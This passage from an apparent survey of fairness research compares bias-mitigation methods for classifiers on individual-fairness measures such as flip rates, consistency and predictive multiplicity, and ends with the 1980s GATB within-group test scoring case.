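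The effect can be the opposite if the original model uses the protected attribute. Suppose a model scores every applicant 20 points lower as a member of group B than as a member of group A. With a cutoff of 60 for both groups, the lender would accept someone who scores 65 as a member of A but refuse the same person, with a score of 45, as a member of B. After reject-option classification with a margin of 10, the cutoffs are 70 for A and 50 for B, and the lender refuses this person in either group. The 20-point difference in cutoffs cancels the 20-point penalty for every applicant, so no decisions flip. A developer cannot predict the change in the flip rate without knowing how much the original model relied on the attribute.

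### A method that starts from individual bias

Lohia and colleagues observed that a post-processing method can change almost any set of decisions to close a gap in approval rates, because the gap depends only on averages. Reject-option classification chooses people near the cutoff, while equalised-odds post-processing changes decisions at random within each group. Their own method instead chooses people whom the model scores lower because of their group:

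1. Take a validation sample, which does not need true outcomes. Score each member of the disadvantaged group twice, once as a member of each group.
2. Subtract the score as a member of the disadvantaged group from the score as a member of the other group. The result is the person's individual bias score.
3. Mark everyone whose bias score exceeds a threshold τ. Choose τ so that the disparate impact ratio in the sample is between 0.8 and 1.25.
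4. Train a second classifier, the bias detector, to predict from a person's other features whether they would be marked.
5. When a new applicant from the disadvantaged group arrives, run the detector. If it flags the applicant, give them the decision they would have received in the other group. Leave all other decisions unchanged.

Lohia and colleagues argue that scoring every new applicant twice, instead of using the detector, can be expensive when a company pays for each query, especially with several protected attributes. The threshold also prevents the method from correcting more cases than the group measure requires.

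The experiments compared the three post-processing methods on six problems: predicting income by sex and race on the Adult data, credit risk by sex and age on German Credit, and reoffending by sex and race on COMPAS. Each problem used 25 random splits of the data into training, validation and test sets. Both baseline methods needed true outcomes in the validation set.

Equalised-odds post-processing and reject-option classification sometimes raised the flip rate, while the new method never did. It had the lowest flip rate on the four German Credit and COMPAS problems and stayed closest to the original model's balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates. Reject-option classification had the lowest flip rate on the two Adult problems but lost balanced accuracy. It also did better than the new method on disparate impact in five of the six problems. The Adult result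 may be because the original models gave lower scores to women and to non-white people, and the separate cutoffs partly cancelled that difference.

The new method never raised the flip rate because it can only remove flips. It gives a flagged person the same decision in either group and leaves everyone else's pair of decisions unchanged. Its results on disparate impact were weaker because it can remove only the part of a gap that comes from the model's direct use of the protected attribute. In the lending example with a common cutoff, the score does not depend on group, so every bias score is zero. The method would change nothing, and the disparate impact ratio would stay at 0.67.

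The method also corrects flips in only one direction. If a model favours some women and disadvantages others because of their sex, the method doesn't change the decisions for the favoured women. This protects people from losing a loan they would otherwise have had, but some flips remain.

### Different methods change different people

If developers can close the same gap between groups by changing different sets of decisions, two models can have equal overall scores but decide differently about the same people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, measured how much this matters for bias mitigation. On each of five datasets, they trained a neural network for accuracy alone, applied several mitigation methods to reach similar accuracy and group fairness, and recorded which people received a different decision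 under each method.

They then divided the number of people whose decisions every method changed by the number whose decisions at least one method changed. This overlap was below 9% on every dataset. On the Credit data, which concern payment defaults, it was below 2% for the methods that aimed at parity.

The overlap is a strict measure because it counts a person only if every method changes their decision. It also depends on how many decisions each method changes. On the Credit data, reject-option classification changed 0.42% of decisions and exponentiated gradient changed 18.41%, so the overlap could not have been much above 2% even if exponentiated gradient had changed every decision that reject-option classification did. On the Adult data, the methods changed more similar numbers of decisions, so the low overlap there is better evidence that they affected different people.

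Krco and her co-authors also ran each method ten times. The table compares the average share of decisions that a method changed per run with the share it changed in all ten runs.

| Method | Adult, average | Adult, every run | COMPAS, average | COMPAS, every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentiated gradient | 18.89% | 0.06% | 31.12% | 29.70% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 11.55% | 4.15% | 16.54% | 1.51% |
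| Reject-option classification | 11.17% | 11.17% | 13.64% | 13.64% |
| Group-specific thresholds | 8.57% | 8.49% | 15.98% | 13.52% |

On Adult, exponentiated gradient changed different people's decisions in different runs, and almost no one's decision changed in every run, so who gained or lost depended largely on chance. The method's random draws may partly explain this. Exponentiated gradient was also less accurate than the other methods, at 77% compared with 82% to 83% for three of them, so this is not a comparison between equally accurate models. On COMPAS, it changed the decisions of nearly the same people each time, so the method is not always this unstable.

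Reject-option classification was perfectly stable because it applies a fixed rule, and Krco and colleagues applied it to the same trained network each time. Retraining the network would change the scores and therefore which people fall near the cutoff.

The methods also differed in whom they made worse off. On Adult, each of the methods below raised the ratio of women's to men's rates of favourable predictions from 0.36 to at least 0.90, but the rates themselves differed widely between methods.

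| Classifier | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 27.89% | 8.77% |
| Learned fair representations | 17.43% | 17.87% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 14.48% | 14.12% |
| Reject-option classification | 9.32% | 8.77% |

Reject-option classification reached parity by withdrawing favourable predictions from men, while the rate of favourable predictions for women did not change. The usual version also approves women near the cutoff, so this implementation appears to have applied only half of the rule. A developer who looked only at accuracy and the parity ratio would have had no reason to prefer a method that helped women.

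More than 37% of the changes that exponentiated gradient made on Adult, and more than 15% of those from learned fair representations, did not help to close the gap, because they gave a favourable prediction to a man or took one from a woman. Krco and her co-authors suggest that some of these changes may have been necessary to keep the model accurate. They also found that for people under about 26, the ratio of approval rates stayed below 0.5 with most methods, although it was close to 1 for the whole sample.

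These results describe how the decisions about individual people change after mitigation. They do not include flip rates or comparisons between similar people. Many changes can make a classifier either more or less individually fair. For example, if the original model penalised women directly, removing the penalty would change many decisions and lower the flip rate.

### Why a fairness constraint can add arbitrariness

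*Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a fairness requirement can increase predictive multiplicity, even though fewer models satisfy it. In the paper's example, a classifier applies a single cutoff to everyone's score, and one cutoff is more accurate than all others. Its true positive and false positive rates differ between two groups by an average of 0.15. If the developer requires an average difference of no more than 0.1, that cutoff is no longer allowed, and two others tie as the most accurate of those that remain. People who score between those two cutoffs get a decision that depends on which one the developer happens to choose.

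They also proved that group fairness places no useful limit on disagreement between models. Suppose each of ten models is wrong about 10% of every group. Each of these models is equally accurate for all groups, but if each is wrong about a different tenth, every person gets a wrong decision from one of them. This is a worst case, and real models trained on the same data tend to make many of the same mistakes.

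Long and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random seed, the number that starts the random steps in training, and applied fairness methods to each. On Brazilian college entrance exam data, the average difference in error rates between racial groups fell from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But exponentiated gradient and reject-option classification made scores vary less between the ten models for the more stable half of students and much more for the other half. In another experiment on students' performance, about half of the students got consistent predictions after mitigation, but for 20% the predictions were comparable to a coin flip.

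Models trained with exponentiated gradient had similar variation under strict and loose limits on group differences, and both differed from the original models. The variation therefore seems to come more from the method than from how much fairness the developer asks for. A third method, which also adjusts a finished model, produced models that agreed on 90% of the students.

These figures may overstate the increase, because Long and colleagues measured variation in scores. The original models gave probabilities, but the version of reject-option classification that they tested gave only 0 or 1. If a student's probability moves from 0.49 to 0.51, the original score changes by only 0.02, but a score that records only the decision changes from 0 to 1. Counting changed decisions before and after mitigation would be a fairer comparison.

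The study also helps interpret the perfect stability of reject-option classification in Krco's results. Long and colleagues applied the method to ten models instead of one, and it then became a source of variation. A developer who wants to know how arbitrary a method is should retrain the whole system, including the model that post-processing adjusts.

Their remedy is to average the scores of several models. If two teams each average m models with equal weights, the probability that their scores for a given person differ by ν or more is at most

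4e^(−ν²m/2)

This guarantee is weak for small differences. To ensure with 95% probability that two averages differ by less than 0.1, each team would need to average almost 900 models. In the experiments, however, averaging only 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on data about US high-school students reduced variation to the level of the original models. The averaged models still had small group differences, although the theory does not guarantee this. Averaging makes decisions more repeatable, but it does not remove a difference in treatment that all the models share.

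### Changes of rank within a group

A fairness method can also change the order of people within a group. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking Individuals*, compared rankings before and after mitigation with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, a value of 0.8 means that 10% of pairs are in the opposite order in the two rankings. The table gives the results for adversarial debiasing on five datasets.

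| Dataset | Everyone | Within the disadvantaged group | Within the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.729 | 0.780 | 0.812 |
| COMPAS | 0.805 | 0.926 | 0.946 |
| Dutch census | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.913 |
| Law school | 0.908 | 0.896 | 0.907 |
| Student performance | 0.515 | 0.731 | 0.678 |

On COMPAS, about 10% of all pairs changed order but only 3% to 4% of pairs within a group did, so the method mostly moved one group relative to the other. On Adult, about 11% of pairs of women and 9% of pairs of men changed order. This fits the prediction that adversarial debiasing changes which features affect the ranking. However, retraining an ordinary network would also change its ranking somewhat, so mitigation may not have caused all of these changes.

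Post-processing does not change the scores, so τ is 1 by definition. A τ of 1 can hide unequal treatment, because equalised-odds post-processing picks at random which decisions to change and may reject one person while approving another in the same group with a lower score.

Whether changing the order of people within a group makes a model fairer depends on whether the original order was biased. Suppose a model scores all women 10% too low. The order among women is still correct, and a lower cutoff for women solves the problem. If the model scores only women with career breaks too low, a correction has to move them ahead of some other women. Goethals and colleagues prove more generally that if the original scores rank people correctly within each group, the best fair decisions use a separate cutoff for each group, and there is no reason to change anyone's rank within their group. This agrees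 with Wilms and Heitz's result on the best rules for group fairness. Developers may still need another method if the law forbids separate cutoffs or they don't know each applicant's group.

To check whether the new order was better, the study measured how often the model ranked a person with a good outcome above a person with a bad one. On Adult, adversarial debiasing raised this rate from 81.1% to 83.4% among women and from 82.6% to 84.3% among men. On COMPAS, the rate fell slightly in both groups. The check depends on accurate outcome records. If employers underpaid the women with career breaks, a ranking that corrected the bias would look worse by this test.

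The study also found that mitigation can greatly change how many people get a favourable decision. On Adult, where 23.9% of people have high incomes, the share with a favourable prediction ranged from 0.5% with learned fair representations to 39.3% with reject-option classification. In experiments by Krco and her co-authors on the same dataset, reject-option classification gave favourable predictions to only about 9% of people. The two teams used different implementations and settings, so a developer can learn little from a method's name about whether it will extend approvals to one group or withdraw them from the other.

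Differences of this size also make individual measures hard to compare. A model that approves 0.5% of applicants will have a consistency close to 1 however it chooses them, because nearly everyone gets the same refusal as their neighbours. Most lenders and employers can also approve only a limited number of people, so developers should adjust every method to the same overall approval rate before comparing flip rates or consistency.

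### What large benchmarks measure

The largest comparisons cover more mitigation methods and more types of model than the studies above, but they measure only group fairness. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested 17 methods on eight tasks with seven types of model, and repeated each test 50 times. Its four fairness measures were the statistical parity gap and the differences between groups in true positive rates, average odds and overall error rates.

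The methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases and significantly reduced predictive performance in 53%. In 25% of cases, they made both worse. The most successful method beat the others in only 30% of cases.

Reweighing did well in this comparison, which judged each method against a crude alternative that replaces some of the model's predictions with the most common outcome. It beat this alternative or improved both fairness and performance in 77% of cases. The paper suggests that reweighing works well because it leaves features and outcomes unchanged and so adds no noise to the data. For the same reason, it might disturb individual decisions less than other methods do, but the benchmark contains no measure that could confirm this.

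*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined which groups gain and lose when eight methods are applied to 44 tasks, 32 of which involved a single protected attribute. In those 32, the advantaged group's approval rate fell significantly in 52% of tests and rose in 7%, while the disadvantaged group's rate rose in 64% and fell in 3%. The paper calls this a zero-sum pattern, in contrast to earlier findings on image and text models, where mitigation often made results worse for every group.

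The disadvantaged group's gain did not always match the advantaged group's loss. With reweighing, the advantaged group's average approval rate fell from 48.9% to 44.6%, and the disadvantaged group's rose from 34.8% to 38.5%. With adversarial debiasing, the advantaged group's rate fell to 46.2%, but the disadvantaged group's rose by only 0.6 points. These averages don't show how many people gained or lost a loan. A rise of four points could mean that four people in a hundred gained one, or that 14 gained one and ten lost one.

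To avoid losses, the same study applied one of the methods, MirrorFair, only to the disadvantaged group and kept the original model for everyone else. MirrorFair combines a model trained on the original data with one trained on a counterfactual version. Compared with using MirrorFair for everyone, this restored approvals to the advantaged group but raised the overall approval rate by only one percentage point. The statistical parity gap was significantly larger in 16 of the 32 tasks. Two people with the same features are now scored by different models if they belong to different groups, so this approach could also raise the flip rate, which the study did not measure.

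Two benchmarks from 2026 also rely on group measures. Boubekraoui and colleagues extended exponentiated gradient to handle decisions with more than two outcomes and several fairness requirements at once. They compared the extended method with six other approaches on ten datasets, using three definitions of group fairness. In *FairRF*, d'Alosio, Hort and colleagues define individual fairness but evaluate their method and 26 alternatives with group measures.

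FairRF illustrates what such an evaluation can miss. The method reverses the protected attribute in a random 10% to 100% of the training records, trains a random forest on the result, and searches for the versions with the best combinations of accuracy and statistical parity. If it reverses half of the records, the attribute no longer carries any information and the model is unlikely to rely on it. If it reverses all of them, the model applies to women what it learned from men's records, and vice versa. A direct penalty for women then becomes an advantage of similar size, which may close the parity gap by offsetting differences in other features. The flip rate could be as high as before, with most flips now favouring women, but the group measures would not distinguish this model from one that ignores sex.

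## Experiments on methods designed to improve both

Several methods aim both to narrow gaps between groups and to treat similar people similarly. One, a post-processing method by Lohia and colleagues, changes decisions only for people whom the model scores lower because of their group. Others adjust a model's scores, learn a new description of each person, add penalties during training or delete training records. Researchers have tested these methods on mostly the same public datasets but with different measures of individual fairness, and a method can improve one of those measures while making another worse.

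### Equalised odds with a lottery

Raising or lowering a group's cutoff changes its true positive and false positive rates together, so a lender with one cutoff per group may be unable to equalise both, as equalised odds requires. Hardt and colleagues solved this with two cutoffs per group and a lottery between them:

1. Refuse everyone below the lower cutoff.
2. Approve everyone above the upper cutoff.
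3. Approve each person in between with a fixed probability p.

This is equivalent to choosing one of the two cutoffs at random for each applicant, so the group's error rates are a weighted average of the rates that the two cutoffs would produce.

Suppose the lender with ten applicants per group wants to approve 90% of the people who would repay. In group A, a cutoff of 75 approves 80% of those who would repay and nobody who would default, while a cutoff of 55 approves everyone who would repay and 40% of those who would default. Using each cutoff half the time gives a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 20%. In group B, the lender gets the same rates by choosing between cutoffs of 55 and 50.

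| Score | Chance of approval in group A | Chance of approval in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 75 or more | 100% | 100% |
| 55 to 74 | 50% | 100% |
| 50 to 54 | 0% | 50% |
| Below 50 | 0% | 0% |

The rule satisfies equalised odds, but nine of the twenty applicants would have a different chance of approval if they were in the other group. Within group A, an applicant who scores 55 has the same chance as one who scores 70, while one who scores 50 has none.

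In group B, the lender could have approved 90% of the people who would repay, with a false positive rate of 10%, by choosing between cutoffs of 60 and 50. Equalised odds rules this out because the lender cannot achieve the same rates in group A. Every group's result is therefore only as good as that of the group in which the score predicts worst. Hardt and his co-authors regard this as an advantage because it gives the lender a reason to improve its predictions for that group.

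Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, examined the effect of the lottery using real credit scores from 2003 for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers in the United States. For white applicants, the cutoffs were 25 and 50, with a 50% chance of approval in between. An applicant who scored 25 had the same chance of a loan as one who scored 49.5, despite being 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant who scored 24.5 had no chance, although they were only 1.03 times as likely to default as someone who scored 25.

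### Replacing the lottery with a curve

Small and her or his co-authors' solution is to let the chance of approval rise gradually between the cutoffs.

 In the simplest version, the curve consists of two straight lines. If t₀ and t₁ are the lower and upper cutoffs, the lines meet at

τ = t₀ + (1 − p)(t₁ − t₀)

The chance rises from 0 at t₀ to p at τ, then to 1 at t₁. Placing the join at τ keeps the average chance between the cutoffs equal to p if scores are evenly spread. Real scores are not evenly spread, so each curve needs its own values of t₀, t₁ and p to satisfy equalised odds. Small and colleagues also tried three smoother curves.

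For white applicants, the two-line curve runs from 9.5 to 52, with p equal to 0.348. Under its formula, an applicant who scores 24.5 has an 18.8% chance, one who scores 25 has a 19.5% chance, and one who scores 49.5 has an 89% chance. The chance no longer jumps at 25, and a higher score within the range now always improves it.

This barely worsened the other measures. No group's accuracy changed by more than 0.016 percentage points. The equalised-odds difference stayed below 0.0002, compared with 0.28 when each group had the single cutoff that maximised accuracy. The Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest rise in the chance of approval per point of score, fell from infinity to between 0.027 and 0.416 for white, Black and Asian applicants.

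A finite constant can still allow large differences between applicants with similar scores. Under the two-line curve, a Black applicant's chance rises from 0 at a score of 20.5 to 83% at about 24.2, or 22 percentage points per point of score. The curves also widened the range of scores in which white applicants faced a lottery, from 25 points to at least 42.5.

The larger limitation is that the curves compare people only within a group. Small and colleagues assume that two people who differ in a protected attribute cannot count as similar. The table shows the chance of approval for an applicant who scores 32, calculated from their published settings.

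| Group | Chance with the fixed lottery | Chance with the two-line curve |
|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 28% |
| Black | 97% | 90% |
| Hispanic | 100% | 100% |
| Asian | 0% | 0% |

An auditor who changed only the applicant's race would find very large differences under either rule. Like the "fair affirmative action" of Dwork and her co-authors, the method keeps similar treatment within groups but gives it up between them.

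Hispanic applicants do not get a curve. The credit score predicted repayment least well for them at the chosen error rates, so they kept a single cutoff of 30, where their chance of approval still jumps from 0 to 100%. The paper proposes a new criterion, "equalised individual odds", which requires every chance of approval available to one group to be available to the others. The single cutoff also breaks this criterion, because a Hispanic applicant can never have a 50% chance.

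A test on COMPAS scores, which predict reoffending, gave similar results for four groups defined by race and sex. The equalised-odds difference fell from 0.148 to less than 0.0003, and switching from the lottery to a curve changed accuracy by at most 0.025 points. The single cutoff still applied to African-American men. In both tests, Small and colleagues had only the scores, so they had to assume that the original model gave similar people similar scores.

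### Learned fair representations

Zemel and colleagues proposed replacing each person's record with a new description that hides group membership. The description is a set of weights on prototypes, which are typical profiles that the method learns from the data. For person x and prototypes v₁ to v_K, the weight on prototype k is

weight on k = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x, vⱼ))

A prototype close to the person gets a large weight, and the weights add up to 1. Each prototype also has a predicted outcome between 0 and 1, and a person's score is the weighted average of these outcomes. If two prototypes have outcomes of 0.9 and 0.2, someone with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gets a score of 0.69.

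Training minimises a sum of three penalties:

total loss = A_z × L_z + A_x × L_x + A_y × L_y

- **L_z** is the difference between the groups' average weights, added up over all prototypes.
- **L_x** is the information lost when the method reconstructs people's original records from their weights.
- **L_y** is the prediction error.

The developer chooses the multipliers A_z, A_x and A_y. If L_z is zero, both groups have the same average weights and so the same average score, but their approval rates can still differ once a lender applies a cutoff. With the two prototypes above, everyone in one group could have a weight of 50% on each prototype and a score of 0.55, while half of the other group scores 0.9 and half scores 0.2. Both groups average 0.55, but a cutoff of 0.5 approves all of the first group and half of the second.

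The method promotes individual fairness less directly, by giving similar weights to people with similar records. Its loss contains no penalty for treating two similar people differently. One version also measures distance differently in each group. In the paper's example, economics grades might predict success at university in one community, while sporting achievement might predict it in another. Under this version, a man and a woman with identical records could get different scores.

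Zemel and her or his co-authors' experiments

 used German Credit, the Adult census data and a health dataset, and compared the method with ordinary and regularised logistic regression and with a naive Bayes method that relabels training records. They reported good results on all three datasets. They measured consistency, but they chose each method's settings by its accuracy and statistical parity gap.

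*Accurate Fairness* (Li, Wu and Su, 2022) later tested learned fair representations on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS. On average, consistency, which measures how similar neighbours' predictions are, rose from 0.928 for an ordinary neural network to 0.970. But the flip rate, the share of people whose prediction changes when a protected attribute is changed, also rose, from 6.7% to 10.3%. A developer who measured individual fairness only by consistency would have concluded that it had improved. Accuracy fell from 87.1% to 81.4%, and the statistical parity gap narrowed only from 10.5 to 9.6 points.

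### One penalty for each kind of fairness

Liu and Wong argue in *Adversarial Learning of Group and Individual Fair Representations* that the older method pursues individual fairness too indirectly. Their method, GIFair, adds an explicit penalty for treating neighbours differently. The developer sets a weight of α on prediction error, β on group unfairness and δ on individual unfairness.

An encoder turns each record into a new representation, and a classifier makes predictions from it. Two adversaries look for unfairness that the representation still permits. Each round of training has three steps:

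1. Train the group adversary to make its average output differ as much as possible between the groups.
2. Train the individual adversary to give different outputs to as many pairs of neighbours as possible.
3. Adjust the encoder and classifier to reduce the total loss, which includes both adversaries' success.

Liu and Wong proved that the best possible adversaries would set limits on how unfair any classifier trained on the representation can be. If the best group adversary can create a gap of only three percentage points, no such classifier can have a larger statistical parity gap. If the best individual adversary can separate only 10% of neighbouring pairs, the classifier's consistency is at least 0.9. Training may not find the best adversaries, so a developer still has to measure the finished classifier's parity gap and consistency.

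The experiments used Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, with ten neighbours per person and five runs for each setting. In a case study on COMPAS, the model with both penalties predicted that 40% of African-American defendants and 38% of others would reoffend, compared with 47% and 29% with only the individual penalty.

Liu and Wong also looked at pairs of defendants whose records were identical except for a one-day difference in the time between screening and arrest. In 14 of these pairs, the two defendants got different predictions with only the group penalty, compared with one pair with both penalties. This is good evidence that a group penalty alone can leave arbitrary differences between individuals' predictions, although the paper does not give the total number of such pairs.

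On German Credit, at an accuracy of about 76%, GIFair had a statistical parity gap of about 0.02, compared with at least 0.03 for the other methods. The test set has 300 people, about 80 of them in the protected age group, so a change of one percentage point in the gap amounts to less than one decision in that group. The gain in consistency at the same accuracy, from 0.772 to 0.792, came from a variant called GIFair-focal.

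In the combined loss, the individual penalty was usually much smaller than the other two terms, so equal weights gave it little influence. GIFair-focal addresses this by multiplying each loss L by (1 − L)^γ, which gives small losses more weight. With γ = 1, a loss of 0.6 gets a weight of 0.4 and a loss of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.9. But this formula replaces the weights α, β and δ, so the developer can no longer choose to prioritize one kind of fairness.

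GIFair's encoder does not take the protected attribute as an input, so its flip rate is zero at any setting.

### Whether accuracy and fairness can improve together

Li and his or her

 co-authors argue that individual fairness need not reduce accuracy. Their criterion, accurate fairness, compares the prediction for every version of a person with that person's recorded outcome. For a person with features x, protected attribute a and recorded outcome y, a classifier f must satisfy

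D(y, f(x, a′)) ≤ K d((x, a), (x, a′))

for every possible value a′ of the protected attribute. When a′ is the person's actual attribute, the distance on the right is zero, so the prediction must be correct. For other values, it must be close to the same recorded outcome.

To train a "Siamese" model, the developer copies each record once for every other value of the protected attribute and gives each copy the original outcome. The model then learns from all the copies together. The table compares this method with an ordinary network and with SenSeI, an earlier method that penalises changes in the prediction when sensitive features change. The figures are averages over Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, with ten runs on each.

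| Measure | Ordinary network | SenSeI | Siamese method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.1% | 85.1% | 87.4% |
| Flip rate | 6.7% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Consistency | 0.928 | 0.957 | 0.934 |
| Parity gap, original data | 10.5 points | 5.8 points | 11.1 points |
| Parity gap, data with copies | 4.5 points | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |

The Siamese method greatly reduced the flip rate without losing accuracy. The share of people who got a correct prediction that did not depend on their protected attributes rose from 82.7% to 86.7%. Overall accuracy rose by 0.3 points, which is less than the variation between runs. The paper's main reported accuracy gain, 13.69%, is relative to the average of four other mitigation methods, one of which was only 65% accurate.

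Li and colleagues' claim that accurate fairness can bring individual and group fairness together holds only for the data with copies. In that data, both groups have identical features, so a low flip rate guarantees a small parity gap. The gap did not shrink among the real people in the datasets, whose features differ by group. SenSeI provides better evidence that both kinds of fairness can improve at once. It nearly halved the gap among real people and almost eliminated flips, while accuracy fell by two points.

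When every copy has the same outcome, the protected attribute does little to help the model predict it. Leaving the attribute out would be simpler and would make the flip rate exactly zero, but the comparison does not include such a model. The criterion also treats the recorded outcome as correct. If a manager unfairly refused to promote a woman, the method trains the model to refuse both her and her male copy.

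The same paper applied the method to 68,191 records from Ctrip, a travel company, to see whether customers' habits affected which room services a model recommended at the same price. It measured individual fairness as the share of customers whose recommendation did not depend on their habits. With a five-layer network, this share rose from 35% to 96%, while accuracy fell from 66.6% to 65.5%. With a three-layer network, the share rose from 52% to 90% and accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points. Both drops in accuracy were much smaller than many arguments about a trade-off between fairness and accuracy suggest.

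### Deleting training records that flip

Another approach uses the flip test to clean the training data. The developer trains a model, runs the flip test on every training record, deletes the records whose predictions change, and trains a new model on the rest.

Situation testing checks whether a classifier's prediction for a person changes when only a protected attribute is changed. Fairway, an earlier method, combines this test with a search for settings that balance fairness and accuracy. Fair-SMOTE generates artificial records until every combination of group and outcome is equally common, then deletes the records whose predictions change under the test.

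In *Evaluating the Impact of Situation Testing on SMOTE-Based Sampling Techniques*, Heidarpour Shahrezaei, Mc Daid and Loughran tested the deletion step separately. They used ten datasets and five types of classifier, and repeated each experiment 50 times. They applied the step both to the original data and to data rebalanced by each of six methods. The table shows how often deletion made a significant difference on the original data, with one protected attribute at a time.

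| Measure | Better | No significant difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | 36 | 36 | 3 |
| Statistical parity | 41 | 30 | 4 |
| Equal opportunity | 37 | 34 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 4 | 51 | 20 |
| Balanced accuracy | 2 | 38 | 35 |

Deletion improved each group measure in about half of the 75 comparisons and rarely made one worse. Balanced accuracy fell almost as often as fairness improved.

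A likely explanation is that deleting these records weakens the link between group and outcome in the data. If a model favours group A, the records that flip are mostly members of A just above the cutoff and members of B just below it. Deleting them removes many favourable outcomes from A and unfavourable ones from B.

With one protected attribute, the first stage of Fair-SMOTE, which rebalances the data, ranked seventh of 14 approaches on disparate impact and fifth on equal opportunity. Adding the deletion step lowered these ranks to tenth and eighth, and the accuracy rank from ninth to twelfth.

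The step can also remove a lot of data. When Heidarpour Shahrezaei and colleagues tested two protected attributes together with logistic regression, it deleted 12% of the original Adult records, 22% of COMPAS and 24% of German Credit. When applied after rebalancing methods that concentrate on people near the cutoff, it removed up to half of the COMPAS training data. Data rebalanced with Fair-SMOTE lost at most 13%.

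The study describes the deleted records as biased, but a flip shows only that the model's prediction is sensitive to the protected attribute. The recorded outcome may be correct. More importantly, the study scored the retrained models only on group fairness and predictive performance. A retrained model can still learn to use the attribute from the remaining records, so the results do not establish whether deleting records based on individual flips leads to fewer flips. Repeating the flip test on new cases after retraining would show whether it does.

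### The range of tests and newer methods

Other studies also rely heavily on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. Benítez-Peña and colleagues reviewed 16 works that address both kinds of fairness, and their table lists Adult and German Credit in nine works each and COMPAS in eight. Their text says that each dataset appears in about 20% of the works, but that figure seems to be each dataset's share of all dataset uses. They warn that the findings may not apply to images or text, which few of the methods have been tried on.

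The review found public code for nine of the 16 works (56%). It lists no code for the continuous curves, but Small and colleagues link to a repository, so the true figure is at least ten. More than half of the methods use in-processing. Only one work systematically analysed how fairness, accuracy and the amount of computation required affect one another. Most methods also require the developer to know every training record's protected attribute.

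Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver (2023) give each training record a weight based on its Shapley value, which here measures how much the record contributes to the model's fairness. They use the weights to reduce gaps between groups. The weights show which individuals' records contribute to a gap, but the method does not require similar people to get similar decisions.

DualFair, another 2023 method in the review, learns a representation designed for both group fairness and equal treatment of a person and their counterfactual version. Liu and Wong point out that this does not protect two different people who are merely similar. The review also describes methods from 2024 for networks of people and for censored data, in which some outcomes are not yet known. Censored data are common in lending, where many loans are still being repaid when the lender trains its model.

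The method in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) relies on randomised decisions to achieve individual fairness. It also lets the developer set how closely groups' approval rates must agree.

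## Deployed systems and the law that applied to them

Researchers have tested most mitigation methods on public datasets, without using the results to make decisions about real people. Employers, lenders and public agencies that do make such decisions must also obey discrimination law, which can forbid a method that performs well in experiments. Investigators have published detailed accounts of a US employment test, a credit card and a Dutch welfare system, including the measures they used to judge each one.

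### A job test scored within racial groups

In the 1980s, the US Employment Service, a government agency that refers job seekers to employers, used the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) to decide whom to refer. Black and Hispanic applicants had lower average scores, so the agency adjusted the scores by group. A committee of the National Research Council analysed the practice in 1989, in the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*. The scoring had three steps:

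1. Combine an applicant's cognitive, perceptual and psychomotor results into a score for each of five families of jobs.
2. Convert each score to a percentile within the applicant's own group: Black, Hispanic or other.
3. Refer applicants in order of percentile, without telling the employer which group anyone belonged to.

In one job family, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with a raw score of 327 both had a reported score of 70. The agency treated applicants as equals if they had the same rank within their own groups, which Xu and Strohmer call relative similarity.

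The committee judged the test by two ideas of fairness. Predictive fairness requires that people with the same score perform equally well on average, whatever their group, and is close to calibration. Performance fairness requires that equally good workers have the same chance of selection, and is close to equal opportunity. The committee illustrated both with a study of 91 white and 45 Black employed carpenters. The percentages below come from its counts.

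| Measure | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 76% | 29% |
| Good workers who passed | 85% | 50% |
| Poor workers who passed | 45% | 17% |
| People who passed and were good workers | 87% | 62% |
| People who failed but were good workers | 50% | 25% |

The test was unfair to Black workers by the performance standard, because half of the good Black carpenters failed it, compared with 15% of the good white ones. It was unfair to white workers by the predictive standard, because a white carpenter was more likely to be good at the job than a Black carpenter with the same result. Only 13 Black carpenters passed, of whom eight (62%) were good at the job. The figures also depend on supervisors' ratings, which may have been biased.

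The two standards conflict because GATB scores predicted job performance only weakly, with an average correlation that the committee estimated at 0.3. Many capable people score low on a weak test and are wrongly rejected, and they make up a larger share of a group with lower average scores. This happens even if a given score predicts the same performance in every group.

The committee also calculated how large an adjustment performance fairness would require. If m is the difference between the groups' average scores and r is the correlation between score and performance, then in the simplest case

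adjustment = (1 − r²) × m

If the correlation between test scores and performance is 0.3, the adjustment is 91% of the difference between the groups' average scores. The Employment Service's within-group percentiles removed the whole difference, so its method was nearly right by this standard. A test that predicted performance perfectly would need no adjustment.

The next table shows the committee's estimates for a case in which employers see the top 20% of majority applicants. The committee assumed that the groups' averages are 0.9 standard deviations apart and that scores predict performance equally well in both groups.

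| Referral rule | Correlation with job performance | Minority applicants referred |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.22 | 4% |
| Within-group percentiles | 0.20 | 20% |
| Adjustment by the formula | 0.20 | 19% |

The committee concluded that the harm to minority applicants from using raw scores far outweighed the gain in performance, and recommended that some form of adjustment continue. Within-group scoring reduced predictive accuracy more under the committee's alternative assumption that the test slightly overpredicted Black workers' performance, lowering the correlation between scores and performance from 0.23 to 0.18.

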